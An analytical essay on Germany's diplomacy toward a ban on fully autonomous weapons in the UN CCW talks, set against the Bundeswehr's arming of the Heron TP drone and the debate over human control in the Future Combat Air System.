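# German Arms Control Diplomacy and the Bundeswehr's Armed Drones and Autonomous Systems

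## What Germany wants banned and who speaks for it

Germany takes part in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Its government wants a worldwide ban on those that are beyond human control. The German armed forces, the Bundeswehr, are acquiring armed drones and AI-supported loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area and destroy themselves by striking a target. Germany also has a share in the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a project with France and Spain to link a crewed fighter, uncrewed aircraft and a data network. The ban Germany seeks is narrower than the word "ban" suggests, and whether these purchases contradict its diplomacy depends largely on what exactly it has asked other states to give up.

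Two ministries share responsibility for the policy. The Foreign Office (Auswärtiges Amt) leads on arms control diplomacy and has helped to shape the international debate since 2013, according to *Preventive Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2019 study by Dahlmann and Dickow for the Berlin research institute SWP. The Defence Ministry (BMVg) runs the Bundeswehr and its procurement. Both represent Germany in Geneva and at NATO, according to *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026), the federal government's written reply to a question from the opposition party AfD. The Defence Ministry sent this reply, which includes the government's call for a ban, so at least on paper it is not resisting a ban that the Foreign Office wants.

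The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, has no seat at the talks. It has the most influence over operations, because the Bundeswehr needs a specific mandate from parliament for every armed deployment. The government told the AfD that members influence the rules of engagement through these mandates. Members can also hold hearings and table motions, but for years they made little use of these powers on autonomous weapons. Dahlmann and Dickow found that, apart from one subcommittee hearing in 2016, parliamentary debate had dealt almost exclusively with armed drones.

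The forum in Geneva is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. Its 128 states parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a new protocol. Talks on autonomous weapons began there in 2014. A Group of Governmental Experts has led them since 2017, and in 2023 the parties told it to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". That last phrase leaves open the main dispute, which is whether the result should be legally binding.

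### Three categories and one ban

The German government distinguishes between weapons with automated functions, weapons with autonomous functions under human control, and fully autonomous weapons beyond human control. It wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons and international rules for weapons with autonomous functions. It proposed nothing new for automated weapons.

The reply doesn't define these terms. Under a usable definition from Dahlmann and Dickow, a machine is autonomous when it can perform certain tasks in a dynamic environment without human intervention. An automated weapon would instead follow fixed rules in a setting simple enough for those rules to work. Dahlmann and Dickow also warned that the boundary blurs in practice, because assistance software already filters data and prepares decisions that people nominally make.

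The line between autonomous functions and full autonomy is harder to see from the outside, because it depends on the human organisation around the weapon rather than on what the weapon can do. Two drones could run identical software and both be able to find and strike a target without human approval. The German scheme would regulate the drone if a commander had set the purpose and limits of its mission, and ban it if it operated under no one's command.

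### Declaration or treaty

The 2018 coalition agreement between the centre-right CDU/CSU and the centre-left SPD already rejected autonomous weapons "beyond the control of humans" and sought to "condemn them worldwide", in Lorenz Rubner's translation (*Diplomats vs. Robots*, Völkerrechtsblog, 2020). The German verb *ächten* can mean either "condemn" or "outlaw", and Dahlmann and Dickow translated the same aim as "outlawing". Either a political declaration or a treaty could fulfil that promise.

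The government first sought a declaration. According to the think tank ECFR, it did so because France was unwilling to support a full ban and Germany wanted a common position with Paris, especially after Donald Trump's election. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, criticised Germany for going along with France's reluctance.

In the Bundestag, the Greens and the Left made the same complaint. According to Rubner, by 2020 Germany was pushing for universal soft law, meaning commitments without legal force, and mediating between states that wanted an enforceable prohibition and those that opposed one. The two opposition parties wanted a binding ban, if necessary outside the CCW and only among the states willing to sign. In 2020, parliament rejected three initiatives in which they called for such a ban.

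They argued that states can ignore soft law without legal consequences, while a treaty among willing states would gradually draw in hesitant ones. A government that starts by asking for soft law, they said, has given up on a binding rule before negotiations begin. Rubner disagreed, arguing that states sign non-binding texts more readily because they can still depart from them if circumstances change, and that such texts can later grow into treaties or customary law. In Rubner's reading of arms control history, compliance does not seem to depend on whether a text is legally binding. Rubner added that the states ready to bind themselves neither intended nor were able to build autonomous weapons, so a treaty among them would have no effect on the weapons.

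Rubner's main example is the Convention on Cluster Munitions. It began in the CCW, moved out for lack of universal support, and gained 110 parties, but the key states that make and use cluster munitions did not join. This is good evidence that states outside such a treaty stay outside, but weaker evidence against the pull effect, because it does not show whether the treaty changed how those states behave.

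Germany has published only brief reasons for staying in the CCW. France and Germany's *Outline for a normative and operational framework on emerging technologies* (2021) called the convention the appropriate forum, notably because of its multilateral nature. A joint paper by Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden (2022) also cited the convention's object and purpose. In its own paper, Germany (2024) called the CCW "uniquely suited for this difficult endeavour" and argued that building convergence among all the parties was the only way to reach a text acceptable by consensus. All three papers seem to rest on Rubner's point that rules on autonomous weapons are worth little unless the states that will have such weapons take part.

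### What the 2021 paper asked for

France and Germany drew up their outline in June 2021, and the CCW issued it as a working paper dated 27 September. Later accounts differ on how strong it was. Minutes of the FCAS working group, an expert panel on responsible technology, describe a commitment by states. Gerald Mako writes in the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026) that Germany and France have promoted "a legally binding prohibition" since 2021.

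The text is consistent with the minutes. France and Germany proposed a "clear commitment" by the parties not to develop, produce, acquire, deploy or use fully autonomous lethal weapons, which each party would implement through national measures. They neither called for a protocol or treaty nor ruled one out. Their title used the phrase "normative framework", which allowed them to align with both sides, since Human Rights Watch (2019) had already pointed out that some states took it to mean guidelines and others a new treaty.

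Mako also describes the banned weapons differently, as those that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. The 2021 outline covers weapons "operating completely outside human chain of command and control". The 2022 paper connects the two descriptions. Its seven sponsors reasoned that weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law are already prohibited in effect, and that weapons completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command are therefore unlawful. They proposed that states commit to outlaw these weapons and regulate all other lethal weapons with autonomy, which is still called the two-tier approach. On this reasoning, the ban mostly confirms existing law, which probably made it easier to propose to states that want no new law.

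The lower tier is where the detail lies. For any lethal weapon with autonomy that is not fully autonomous, France and Germany wanted among other things:

- a legal review before a state acquires or modifies the weapon, and tests of its reliability;
- commanders and operators who understand the weapon well enough to predict its behaviour and explain it afterwards;
- a mission framework set by people, with an objective, types of target and limits in time and space;
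- human approval for any substantial change to the mission, and an ability to switch the weapon off "unless technically not feasible".

An air defence system can choose and attack its own targets and still escape the ban. Dahlmann and Dickow note that such systems already select and engage targets without human intervention, though in simple and clearly structured surroundings. Suppose a crew guards a base against missiles. The commander sets the sector the system will cover, how long it will run and what kinds of object it may shoot at, and the crew switches it to automatic. When the radar picks up an incoming missile, the software classifies it and launches an interceptor. Nobody approves that particular shot, and there may be no time to. The system is an autonomous weapon by the usual functional definition. But a commander ordered its use and fixed its limits, and the crew can turn it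 off. It therefore belongs in the lower tier, because it is not "completely outside" human control or the chain of command.

Few people object to that result. Lena Rohrbach, who argues for a binding ban in *Maschine am Abzug* (2026), accepts that autonomous missile defence can help to protect civilians. But by the same reasoning, a weapon that searches for vehicles or soldiers over a wide area also falls outside the ban if a commander has fixed the objective, the types of target, the area and the duration. Because of the wording on technical feasibility, even a weapon that its crew cannot call back could be exempt if it met the other conditions. Strict conditions might rule it out, but legal reviewers and commanders in each country would decide that, and the ban itself would not prohibit the weapon.

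French papers spell out how narrow the proposed ban is. France's *Possible consensus recommendations in relation to the clarification, consideration and development* (2021) defines a fully autonomous weapon as one that can act without any human supervision and needs no chain of command. In its submission to the UN Secretary-General, France (2024) described "partially" autonomous weapons as ones to which a military command can assign even high-level functions within a specific framework of action. Germany did not sign these French definitions, but it did sign the joint texts that contain the words "completely outside". It is hard to think of an army that would want a weapon under no command. Dahlmann and Dickow observed that robots are neither under complete human control nor fully autonomous, and if they are right, the ban may cover almost nothing.

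Two governments can both endorse a "two-tier" approach and still disagree about whether to ban most of the weapons that worry campaigners. The Bundestag research service's *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026) describes a version, taken from the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch, with a much wider upper tier than the French-German wording. This tier bans autonomous weapons with an unacceptable risk of violating humanitarian law, including unpredictable ones and those that target people directly. A drone that picked out soldiers by itself would fall under this ban, but the French-German wording would not ban it as long as it flew on a commander's orders.

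### From commitment to negotiations

Germany's working paper of November 2024 uses firmer language than the "commitment" of 2021. The government promised to keep working within the CCW for "an effective prohibition" of fully autonomous weapons and regulations for weapons with autonomous functions. It also wanted every weapon system to be developed, deployed or used only within a framework of human control. The government still did not name the prohibition's legal form, and pursuing it within the CCW made it subject to the consent of every party, including the United States and Russia.

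In September 2025, Brazil declared on behalf of a group of states including Germany and France that the expert group's "rolling text" was a sufficient basis for negotiations. The expert group's Dutch chair had been revising this draft of the elements since 2024. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) lists 39 parties to the convention, including Brazil, and three observers, Kiribati, Samoa and Thailand. Mako counts only the 39 parties, while Richard Moyes (2025), in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, counts all 42 states. Moyes also points out that Britain did not join, although it too prefers the CCW as a forum.

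The group wanted to negotiate "an instrument". Mako calls it a legally binding instrument, again adding to the statement's wording. The addition is understandable, because the signatories praised the draft for taking account of the CCW's existing protocols, which bind the states that join them. But both supporters of a treaty and undecided states could support the statement because it did not say "legally binding". It was still a real shift for Germany, which some years earlier had wanted a political declaration first and was now ready to open negotiations on a text containing prohibitions.

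### The Geneva sessions of 2026

The expert group met twice more, in March and from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Support for negotiations grew quickly that year, mostly at the March meeting. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a tally by a monitoring project, lists 46 states in favour at the end of 2025 and 76 by September 2026, 70 of them parties to the convention. Germany is in this total because of its 2025 signature, but it was not among the 26 countries that the same monitors listed as making five or more contributions in March.

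On the second day of the September session, Germany spoke first on paragraph 25 of the draft, which describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, and promised "utmost flexibility", according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Israel and Greece wanted to limit the description to weapons that engage targets "with lethal force". Norway opposed this, and Belgium feared it would exclude some weapons from the rules. Germany said it could accept the wording as long as a separate clause on uses that cause no loss of life stayed unchanged.

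The other point was an exemption for systems whose operators have determined the specific target or group of targets themselves. Norway explained that a vehicle with a known licence plate is a specific target and a convoy moving down a particular road is a specific group, but "enemy vehicles" in general is neither. On this reading, the air defence crew above, which has told its system to shoot at any incoming missile, would not be exempt. Norway, Britain and others wanted the exemption to depend also on the circumstances of the engagement, which would make it harder to claim. Germany, which was still studying the clause, agreed that "circumstances" was a better fit than the chair's "moment of engagement". Both interventions fit the role of mediator that Rubner described in 2020.

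The group adopted its report by consensus, but only after major concessions. According to Rohrbach, US and Russian delegates attacked wording that had seemed agreed for years. The negotiators removed a reference to ethical standards, the explicit mention of human rights, and the requirement that a person check targets generated by AI. They also weakened or deleted passages on when a weapon needs a new legal review, for example after a software update. The French-German outline of 2021 had included a reference to ethical perspectives and a legal review for modified weapons, so Germany accepted a weaker text than it had earlier proposed. This is the hardest outcome to reconcile with the case for the CCW, because the major powers' participation was supposed to make the rules worth having, and those powers used it to remove rules. Rubner could fairly answer that even this draft is better than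 having nothing, as in 2020, and that no state had to sign a treaty to get it.

All the parties then met for the convention's Seventh Review Conference from 16 November. Rohrbach reports that the Peruvian chair of the responsible committee had suggested drafting a new protocol by 2028. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed a negotiating mandate in October, according to Axel Fersen's blog post *Genfer Killerroboter-Konferenz* (2026), which draws on German press reports. Germany was not one of the seven. The Bundestag's researchers thought a binding protocol rather unlikely because the United States and Russia opposed it.

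Nearly 100 countries at the Geneva talks spoke in favour of negotiating a legally binding ban, but the US and others blocked a specific mandate for negotiations, according to a Swissinfo report reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Midway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots put the number at 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. It is unclear whether Germany was one of them or what its delegation told the conference. Rohrbach counts Germany among the long-standing supporters of binding regulation, and the phrase "effective prohibition" in its 2024 paper also suggests support. Its soft-law course in 2020, the lack of the word "binding" in the 2025 statement and its absence from the October proposal suggest otherwise. Germany's signature on a statement that refers only to "an instrument"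 is not enough to count it among the 98.

The conference ended early on 21 November with a mandate to begin drafting an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots called it the lowest common denominator. The experts have two years to write the text, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026). The parties have not yet decided whether it will bind them.

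## The Bundestag debate over arming the Heron TP drone

For most of a decade, the Bundestag debated arming the Heron TP, a drone that Germany's proposed ban on autonomous weapons would not cover. A crew on the ground flies the large reconnaissance aircraft, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, by remote control. It would fire a missile only after people had chosen the target and approved the shot. Arming a drone does not make it autonomous, and even unarmed aircraft can navigate by themselves. A weapon's autonomy depends on whether people or the machine select and engage the target.

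The Defence Ministry (BMVg) distinguished armed drones from autonomous weapons most clearly in its *Bericht des Bundesministeriums der Verteidigung an den Deutschen Bundestag zur Debatte* (3 July 2020), which urged parliament to arm the drone. The ministry defined its drones as not autonomous because licensed military pilots fly them. It contrasted them with lethal autonomous weapons that are entirely outside human control, which the government rejects. According to the Left party, the government also objected to the word *Kampfdrohne* ("combat drone") because it took the term to mean a machine that makes its own decision to fire.

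That was a fair description of the Heron TP, but the ministry compared the drone only with the extreme case. It left out the government's middle category, weapons with autonomous functions under human control, which was the main subject of the later argument about where armed drones might lead.

### Who decides when the drone fires

The ministry explained the procedure with the example of a drone accompanying ground troops, who talk to its crew by radio and see the same video. When the sensors pick up a hostile act, the crew reports it to a command post in the area of operations, where officers also see the video and check the rules of engagement. If they approve a strike, they send the crew an order with a clearly defined target. The leader of the ground troops then normally calls for the shot. The crew can confirm the aim point through the weapon's own optical sensor, and the drone stays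 overhead afterwards to record the damage.

Except in self-defence, a military superior, usually a major or above, decides whether to strike and must consult a legal adviser. The required rank rises with the likelihood of civilian casualties. In a multinational operation, a national representative (the "red card holder") can veto the strike and stop it immediately. The crew usually works in the area of operations and, according to the ministry, can abort an attack or change its parameters at any time.

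Little of this is specific to armed drones. The ministry called the procedure almost identical to the one for its Tornado jets in the campaign against Islamic State. In *Heron TP*, an analysis for SWP, Dahlmann (2020) observed that the principles adopted demands from the SPD but mostly already applied to the Bundeswehr's unarmed drones and other aircraft.

### From the first plans to the vote of 2022

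Thomas de Maizière, then defence minister, was already arguing for armed drones in 2012 and called weapons ethically neutral. Dahlmann later disputed the claim of neutrality, arguing that a weapon shapes which options its owner sees.

At the time, the Bundeswehr was flying the smaller, unarmed Heron 1. According to a Bundestag paper, the ministry said it chose the Heron TP as the successor because of a missile that was available only in Israel and whose maker refused to fit it to an American drone. General Atomics, the American competitor, sued over the award, and the case lasted for years. Another Bundestag paper cites press reports from June 2017 that the Bundeswehr wanted 60 training missiles for about €25 million and that the SPD intended to block the purchase.

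In 2018 the Bundestag approved the lease of five Heron TP drones that could carry weapons, but it did not approve the weapons themselves. According to a Bundestag paper, the package was to cost €895 million, with €718 million going to Airbus, which operates the system, and €177 million to the Israeli government. This included €50 million to prepare the drones technically for arming. In their coalition agreement that year, the CDU/CSU and SPD had promised that the Bundestag would decide on weapons only after a detailed review of international law, constitutional law and ethics.

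The Defence Ministry, which wanted the weapons, organised this review itself. It opened the series on 11 May 2020, held an event for parliamentarians on 26 May and answered questions in live chats, at a cost of €150,000. The Left called the series an alibi in the questions that led to the federal government's written reply, *Kosten und Nutzen der „Drohnendebatte“* (2020). The party complained that the ministry had allowed no discussion of the missiles and had not invited former American drone pilots who warn against such weapons. The government replied that the series had shown the full range of opinion in society. The Left had a point about the missiles, since their type and maker stayed secret, and the questioners in a later Bundestag paper objected that the Defence Committee could not judge how the missiles worked.

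By December 2020 the ministry had a purchase contract ready, but the SPD refused to agree after signalling that it would. Its co-leader Norbert Walter-Borjans said that the line between defending soldiers and "killing with a joystick" was extremely thin, and that the Bundestag had not debated the matter enough, as DW's *No armed drones for the German army* (2020) reports. This baffled both supporters and opponents, since the debate had been going on for years. Fritz Felgentreu, the SPD's defence spokesman, resigned his post in protest. The liberal FDP (2020), then in opposition, tabled a budget motion to arm the drone quickly.

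Walter-Borjans objected to people killing by remote control, so pointing out that the Heron TP is not autonomous does not answer his objection.

After the 2021 election the SPD formed a government with the Greens and the FDP. In their coalition agreement they promised to allow armed drones during the parliamentary term, under binding and transparent conditions, to protect soldiers on missions abroad. They also promised to work for the international outlawing of lethal autonomous weapons outside human control. The parties evidently thought the two promises were compatible, which they were under the government's definitions.

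On 6 April 2022, six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Defence Committee approved the purchase of 140 missiles for €152.6 million, 60 for training and 80 for operations, according to AFP's *Germany to get weaponised drones for the first time* (2022). Delivery was to take up to two years. The conditions of the purchase require the Bundestag to authorise armed use separately for each area of operations and the crews to be stationed there, and they rule out targeted killings.

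The ministry's reason for buying had changed. In 2020 it cited a camp in Afghanistan and convoys in Mali as examples. In 2022, in a paper seen by AFP, it argued that Russia's attack had changed the security situation in Europe and that arming the drones was "absolutely necessary". But the Heron TP flies at 400 km/h at most, and Dahlmann had already told DW in 2020 that armed drones were unnecessary for national defence because an enemy would quickly shoot down something so slow.

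### Still unarmed in 2026

In December 2022 the Bundesregierung said in *Bewaffnete unbemannte Luftfahrzeuge für die Bundeswehr* (2022), its reply to questions from the AfD, that it expected a first armed capability in mid-2024. It missed that date. In October 2023, after the Hamas attack on Israel, Germany let Israel use two of the five drones, which German soldiers had been using in Israel mainly for training, according to AFP's *Germany allows Israel to use two of its combat drones* (2023). Wall's *Luftwaffe Sees Delay In Introducing Armed Heron TP* reports that the German air force later blamed the military situation in Israel for delays in arming the aircraft.

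The Bundestag's Budget Committee approved the purchase of additional Heron TPs in September 2025, according to Defensemirror.com's *Germany Approves Procurement of Patriot Missiles, Israeli Heron TP Drones* (2025). *ILA 2026* (Jennings, 2026), a June 2026 report from the Berlin air show, describes the German Heron TP as a reconnaissance aircraft based at Jagel in the far north of Germany, and lists its cameras and radar but no weapons.

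On 4 November 2026 the Budget Committee approved a supplementary purchase of weapons for the drone, one of six projects worth nearly €1.5 billion in total, according to Großwald's *Bundestag Budget Committee Clears Six Bundeswehr Projects Worth Nearly EUR 1.5 Billion* (2026). CPM Defence Network's *Haushaltsausschuss bewilligt 6 weitere Beschaffungsvorhaben* (2026) describes the vote as the step that will allow the Bundeswehr to use the drone armed. The armed version was therefore very probably not yet in service, more than four years after parliament had approved the first missiles.

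The Heron TP was always meant as a stopgap until the Eurodrone, a joint project with France, Italy and Spain, was ready. As of 2020, the first Eurodrones were due to be delivered in 2025. By the end of 2022, the government expected the Eurodrone to be operational in 2032 and planned to extend the Heron TP lease until then. The government intends to arm all 21 of Germany's Eurodrones. hartpunkt's *MALE RPAS* (2026) put the extra cost to Germany at about €800 million.

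### Protection, precision and the threshold for force

The case for arming the drone rested mainly on protecting troops, and the ministry's best example came from Kunduz in Afghanistan. On 31 August 2019, soldiers in the German camp watched through an unarmed Heron 1 as Taliban fighters set up a rocket position. The fighters fired eight rockets, four of which landed inside the camp. Nobody was hurt because the drone had given warning, but the soldiers could do nothing to the launchers. The ministry argued that an armed drone could have attacked them at once, while a fighter jet would have had to fly in first. Drone pilots said they felt condemned to watch when comrades came under attack.

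Dahlmann called troop protection a very strong and valid argument for arming the drone, but doubted that five aircraft could do much to protect all of the Bundeswehr's camps and convoys. Critics added that no German soldier had died from hostile action since 2014. The Bundeswehr left Afghanistan in 2021 and Mali in 2023, before the armed drone was ready for either mission.

Supporters also expected fewer civilian deaths. The drone can watch a place for hours before anyone decides to strike, and the ministry had chosen the Heron TP largely because it could carry weapons with a small explosive charge. The crew can also abort a strike, so it has more time and more ways to avoid a mistake than a fast-jet pilot. Dahlmann accepted that long observation can make the choice of targets more precise, but thought that the many civilians killed in drone attacks weakened the argument considerably. The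 ministry answered that other countries' practice did not show how the Bundeswehr would behave. That is reasonable, but the public had to take the claim of precision largely on trust because the missile was secret and there were no German strikes to examine.

Opponents feared that drones would make it too easy to use force, because pilots who were in no danger might shoot more readily and parliament might approve more dangerous missions. In response to the concern about pilots, the ministry pointed to the rule that German crews work in the area of operations, close to the soldiers they support, and to pilots who said they were well aware of what they were doing. The requirement that parliament mandate every mission was a weaker answer to the second concern, since members may grant the mandate if armed drones make a mission look less risky. DW also mentioned that allies might press Germany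 to take on more combat.

The other major fear was targeted killing, because of American drone strikes in Afghanistan, Pakistan and Yemen. The ministry ruled out extrajudicial killings under any circumstances. When the Left Party asked how it distinguished unlawful killings from legitimate attacks on individuals, the government replied that the law of armed conflict permits lethal attacks on the military opponent. The ministry's promise therefore doesn't obviously exclude a planned strike on a known enemy commander during a war. The 2022 conditions rule out "targeted killings" in principle, but how much that adds depends on whether such a strike counts as one.

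### A software update away

On 1 November 2021, during the coalition talks, researchers in artificial intelligence and computer science appealed to the SPD, the Greens and the FDP to stop the arming of drones. They wanted the ban on fully autonomous weapons to cover armed drones too. FIfF-Kommunikation published their appeal in *Die Bewaffnung von Drohnen für die Bundeswehr stoppen* (2021).

They begin with the moral premise that no algorithm should decide to kill a person. They write that a machine registers a human being only as a long list of numbers, and that algorithms can be unreliable and opaque in real situations. The Defence Ministry agreed that, for its own drones, people would always decide on the use of weapons.

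The technical premise is that a software update alone could turn any modern remotely piloted armed drone into a fully autonomous lethal weapon. This is plausible as far as hardware is concerned, since the aircraft already has the cameras, the laser designator and, once armed, the missiles, but the software of 2021 was probably not capable enough. Dahlmann expected drones to gain autonomy one function at a time, and thought that neither the next drone nor the one after it would be a fully autonomous weapon.

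A bigger problem with this premise is that the researchers and the government define "fully autonomous" differently. The researchers use the term for a weapon that attacks people without any further human decision, supervision or chance to abort. If an update let the Heron TP pick and attack its own targets unsupervised within an area a commander had marked out, the researchers would call it fully autonomous, but the government could still place it in its middle category.

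The researchers then argue that nobody could prove such an update had taken place, whereas others can check whether a state has kept its word not to arm its drones. This argument is harder to answer, because an inspector can look under a wing for missiles but can't easily tell what the software will do. However, the German Heron TP had attachment points for missiles years before it had missiles, so the visible difference between armed and unarmed drones is less clear than they suggest.

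Their last premise is that armed drones lead to a gradual drift towards autonomy that parliaments cannot control. Dahlmann found arming five Heron TPs fairly unproblematic in itself but shared this concern. Dahlmann explained that if engineers move functions from the ground station into the aircraft, it reacts faster and depends less on a radio link that an enemy could jam. The ministry's change of purpose strengthens the incentive to do this, since Russian forces would jam a drone's link far more effectively than the Taliban could.

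The government's plans fit the predicted drift. In 2022 it ruled out buying fully autonomous weapons but said that the Bundeswehr should in future have weapons with autonomous functions, and it listed current research on AI methods and armament for uncrewed systems. These plans do not show that the Heron TP caused the drift, since the research covered land and sea as well as air. The Bundeswehr has since turned to loitering munitions, apparently without ever having operated an armed Heron TP, so experience with that aircraft cannot have led it there. The 2022 vote may still have made later purchases easier to defend, but that is a weaker connection than the one described in the appeal.

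The researchers also pointed to Libya, where, according to a UN report, a drone had probably carried out a fully autonomous attack. They conceded that the UN could not confirm this.

The Defence Ministry had faced an earlier version of the argument in its 2020 debates and never really answered it. In the ethics chapter of its report on them, the ministry recorded the question of whether drones were a further step towards automated and then autonomous warfare, and promised to discuss autonomy in chapter 6. That chapter covers mandates, the chain of command, psychological care for crews and the rules of engagement. These show that people would control the Heron TP, but critics had not denied that and were asking about its successors.

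The ministry comes closest to an answer near the end, where it announced that the government was preparing an initiative for international principles on the use of armed drones. Signatory states would accept the principles, including sufficient human control, as binding on their own practice. Dahlmann wanted a Bundestag resolution on autonomous weapons and a Defence Ministry strategy based on it, neither of which existed in September 2020. They seem a better remedy than leaving the drone unarmed, because they would also apply to weapons unrelated to the Heron TP.

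### A dispute between parties

The documents hardly mention the Foreign Office and record neither an objection nor a contribution from it. The Defence Ministry ran the debate series, wrote the report and sent the government's replies to parliament in 2020 and 2022. Its report does not mention the Foreign Office, even in the passage on the international initiative, which would normally be work for diplomats. The documents do not support the idea that arms control diplomats tried to stop the drone, but they are weak evidence of what happened in private, since ministries can settle their differences before anything reaches parliament. Dahlmann wrote that the two ministries jointly set the German position on human control in general.

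In 2020 the CDU, the FDP and the AfD wanted to arm the Heron TP, and the Greens and the Left did not. The SPD was divided. Eva Högl, an SPD member and parliament's commissioner for the armed forces, thought armed drones would make soldiers safer if the Bundestag controlled clear rules for their use.

In December 2020, the Finance Ministry, headed by Olaf Scholz of the SPD, held up the Defence Ministry's purchase request by not passing it on to the parliamentary committees. Sixteen months later, a coalition with Scholz as chancellor and a Green heading the Foreign Office bought the missiles for the Heron TP.

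## Human control in the Future Combat Air System

A Heron TP crew watches video from a single aircraft and fires at a target that people have chosen. In the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a pilot would have worked with several uncrewed aircraft and a data network whose software finds targets, ranks them and proposes a response within seconds. France and Germany gave up the joint fighter in June 2026, but the German government wants to keep the network, where software would have the most influence on human decisions.

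The project had three main parts. The New Generation Fighter was to be a crewed jet. Drones called remote carriers would fly with it, some reusable and others built for a single flight. The combat cloud would pass information and commands between aircraft, satellites, sensors and weapons. Emil Archambault's *How FCAS Can Move Forward* (2025), a memo for the German think tank DGAP, explains that the French company Dassault led the work on the fighter, while Airbus in Germany led on the cloud and the remote carriers. France cared most about the fighter, which it needed for its nuclear deterrent. Germany cared more about the cloud, which could also connect its Eurofighters and F-35s.

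### A panel that could only propose

Airbus and the research institute Fraunhofer FKIE set up the FCAS working group in 2019, and it first met on 26 September that year in Bad Aibling, Bavaria. According to Fraunhofer FKIE, the group's task was to "define and propose" ethical and legal guard rails for the project. It had no power to impose them. Its members worked without pay and were "solely committed to their conscience".

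The group published its agendas and minutes under the name FCAS Forum. The participant lists in its *Topics & Protocols* show that both ministries took part from the start. General Gerald Funke, who headed the FCAS project at the Defence Ministry, came to the first meeting, as did John Reyels, who then worked on conventional arms control at the Foreign Office. Susanne Baumann, the government's commissioner for disarmament and arms control, was on the programme in October 2020. Other members came from Airbus, the air force, the foreign intelligence service BND, universities and political foundations. Theologians and Franz-Josef Overbeck, the Catholic military bishop, represented the churches. Not all members were enthusiasts; Anja Dahlmann, for example, had warned during the drone debate of a gradual drift towards autonomy.

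The Foreign Office's arms control officials met with the people planning the Future Combat Air System, although the manufacturer was one of the hosts. By contrast, the Foreign Office hardly appears in the documents on the Heron TP.

### From observing to acting

Thomas Grohs, Airbus's chief architect for FCAS, described the system to the group in October 2020 as a cycle of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. The FCAS Forum's *Protocol of the working-group on the responsible use of technologies* (2020), the minutes, only outlines this cycle. The cycle is easier to understand through the example the group later chose for a demonstration, a search for the SA-22, a Russian air defence vehicle that carries 12 missiles on a four-axle truck.

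Sensors on the fighter and the remote carriers observe the area, and the cloud merges their data into one picture. Software marks a truck as a probable SA-22. It also filters out whatever it classes as irrelevant, so the pilot can't consider those objects. To orient the pilot, the software works out what the vehicle means for the mission and might suggest a detour, an attack or using another drone for the task. A pilot in a hurry will probably pick one of the options on the screen.

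At the third step, software could replace the human decision altogether. Grohs told the group that the operator would keep ultimate control and responsibility. But how far the system could or should take over the operator's decisions needed very careful thought, and there was "no ethical guideline for this so far". Grohs suggested that engineers might build in interruptions to make people question a decision. In the last step, a remote carrier might fire while the system keeps watching the area. Grohs wanted the system to take decisions only at the lowest possible level and leave more far-reaching ones to a higher level, but the minutes don't record how the two kinds of decision would be distinguished.

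### In the loop, on the loop and the Patriot

In April 2021, the group discussed *The Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in FCAS*, a white paper by Azzano, Boria and seven other Airbus employees. In the paper, a human is "in the loop" if the person makes the decisions and acts. A human is "on the loop" if the system decides and acts while the person monitors it and can intervene, and "out of the loop" if nobody can intervene. If a pilot is distracted and does nothing, the weapon doesn't fire when the pilot is in the loop, but it does when the pilot is on the loop.

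Grohs had promised a human in the loop. Azzano and colleagues asked for "meaningful human control" either in or on the loop, so they would have accepted supervision alone. The narrow ban that Germany and France proposed in 2021 doesn't settle whether the pilot must be in the loop either, since it wouldn't cover a system that the pilot only supervises.

The group's preferred precedent was Patriot, an American air defence system that the Bundeswehr also uses. According to the FCAS Forum's *AG Technical Responsibility Meeting Protocol* (2022), 30 years of automation in Patriot had raised no significant issues, and humans performed the critical functions. The FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility Minutes of the meeting* (2023) repeat this almost word for word.

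A Patriot crew can approve each launch, which keeps a human in the loop, or let the system launch by itself and step in if something looks wrong, which puts a human on the loop. During the Iraq war in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, after the system mistook the aircraft for missiles. The crews at the controls of both batteries did not catch the error.

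Patriot would be a weak comparison for FCAS even if it had a perfect record. It targets objects that fly towards a place it defends, the simple and clearly structured setting that Dahlmann and Dickow described. An FCAS pilot would also look for vehicles on the ground, where a launcher can look much like a construction truck. The software would be spread across the fighter, the drones and the cloud. The group seems to have known that the comparison resolved little, because at both meetings it went straight on to ask what humans should do in FCAS and where the system needed their control.

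At the 2023 meeting, the presenters also distinguished "autonomous systems" from "automated systems of systems such as FCAS". FCAS would then count as an automated weapon under the government's three categories, and Germany has proposed no new rules for automated weapons. The label is doubtful because Azzano and colleagues expected FCAS to rely on "various levels of autonomy".

### Three to five seconds

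Wolfgang Koch, chief scientist at Fraunhofer FKIE and one of the group's two organisers, warned in October 2020 that keeping a human in the loop was "not unproblematic", because people often have no time to react manually to very agile threats such as autonomous weapons. He concluded that the group had to justify high automation and work out which tasks people could delegate to a machine. It might matter, for example, whether a weapon attacked machines or people.

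Six months later, the group discussed how much time a pilot would have for a decision. The first sketch of the SA-22 demonstration allowed 30 seconds. According to the FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility, Minutes of the Meeting* (2021), a participant objected that this was very unrealistic and that the usual window was around 3 to 5 seconds. The SA-22 needs only 4 to 6 seconds from acquiring a target to firing.

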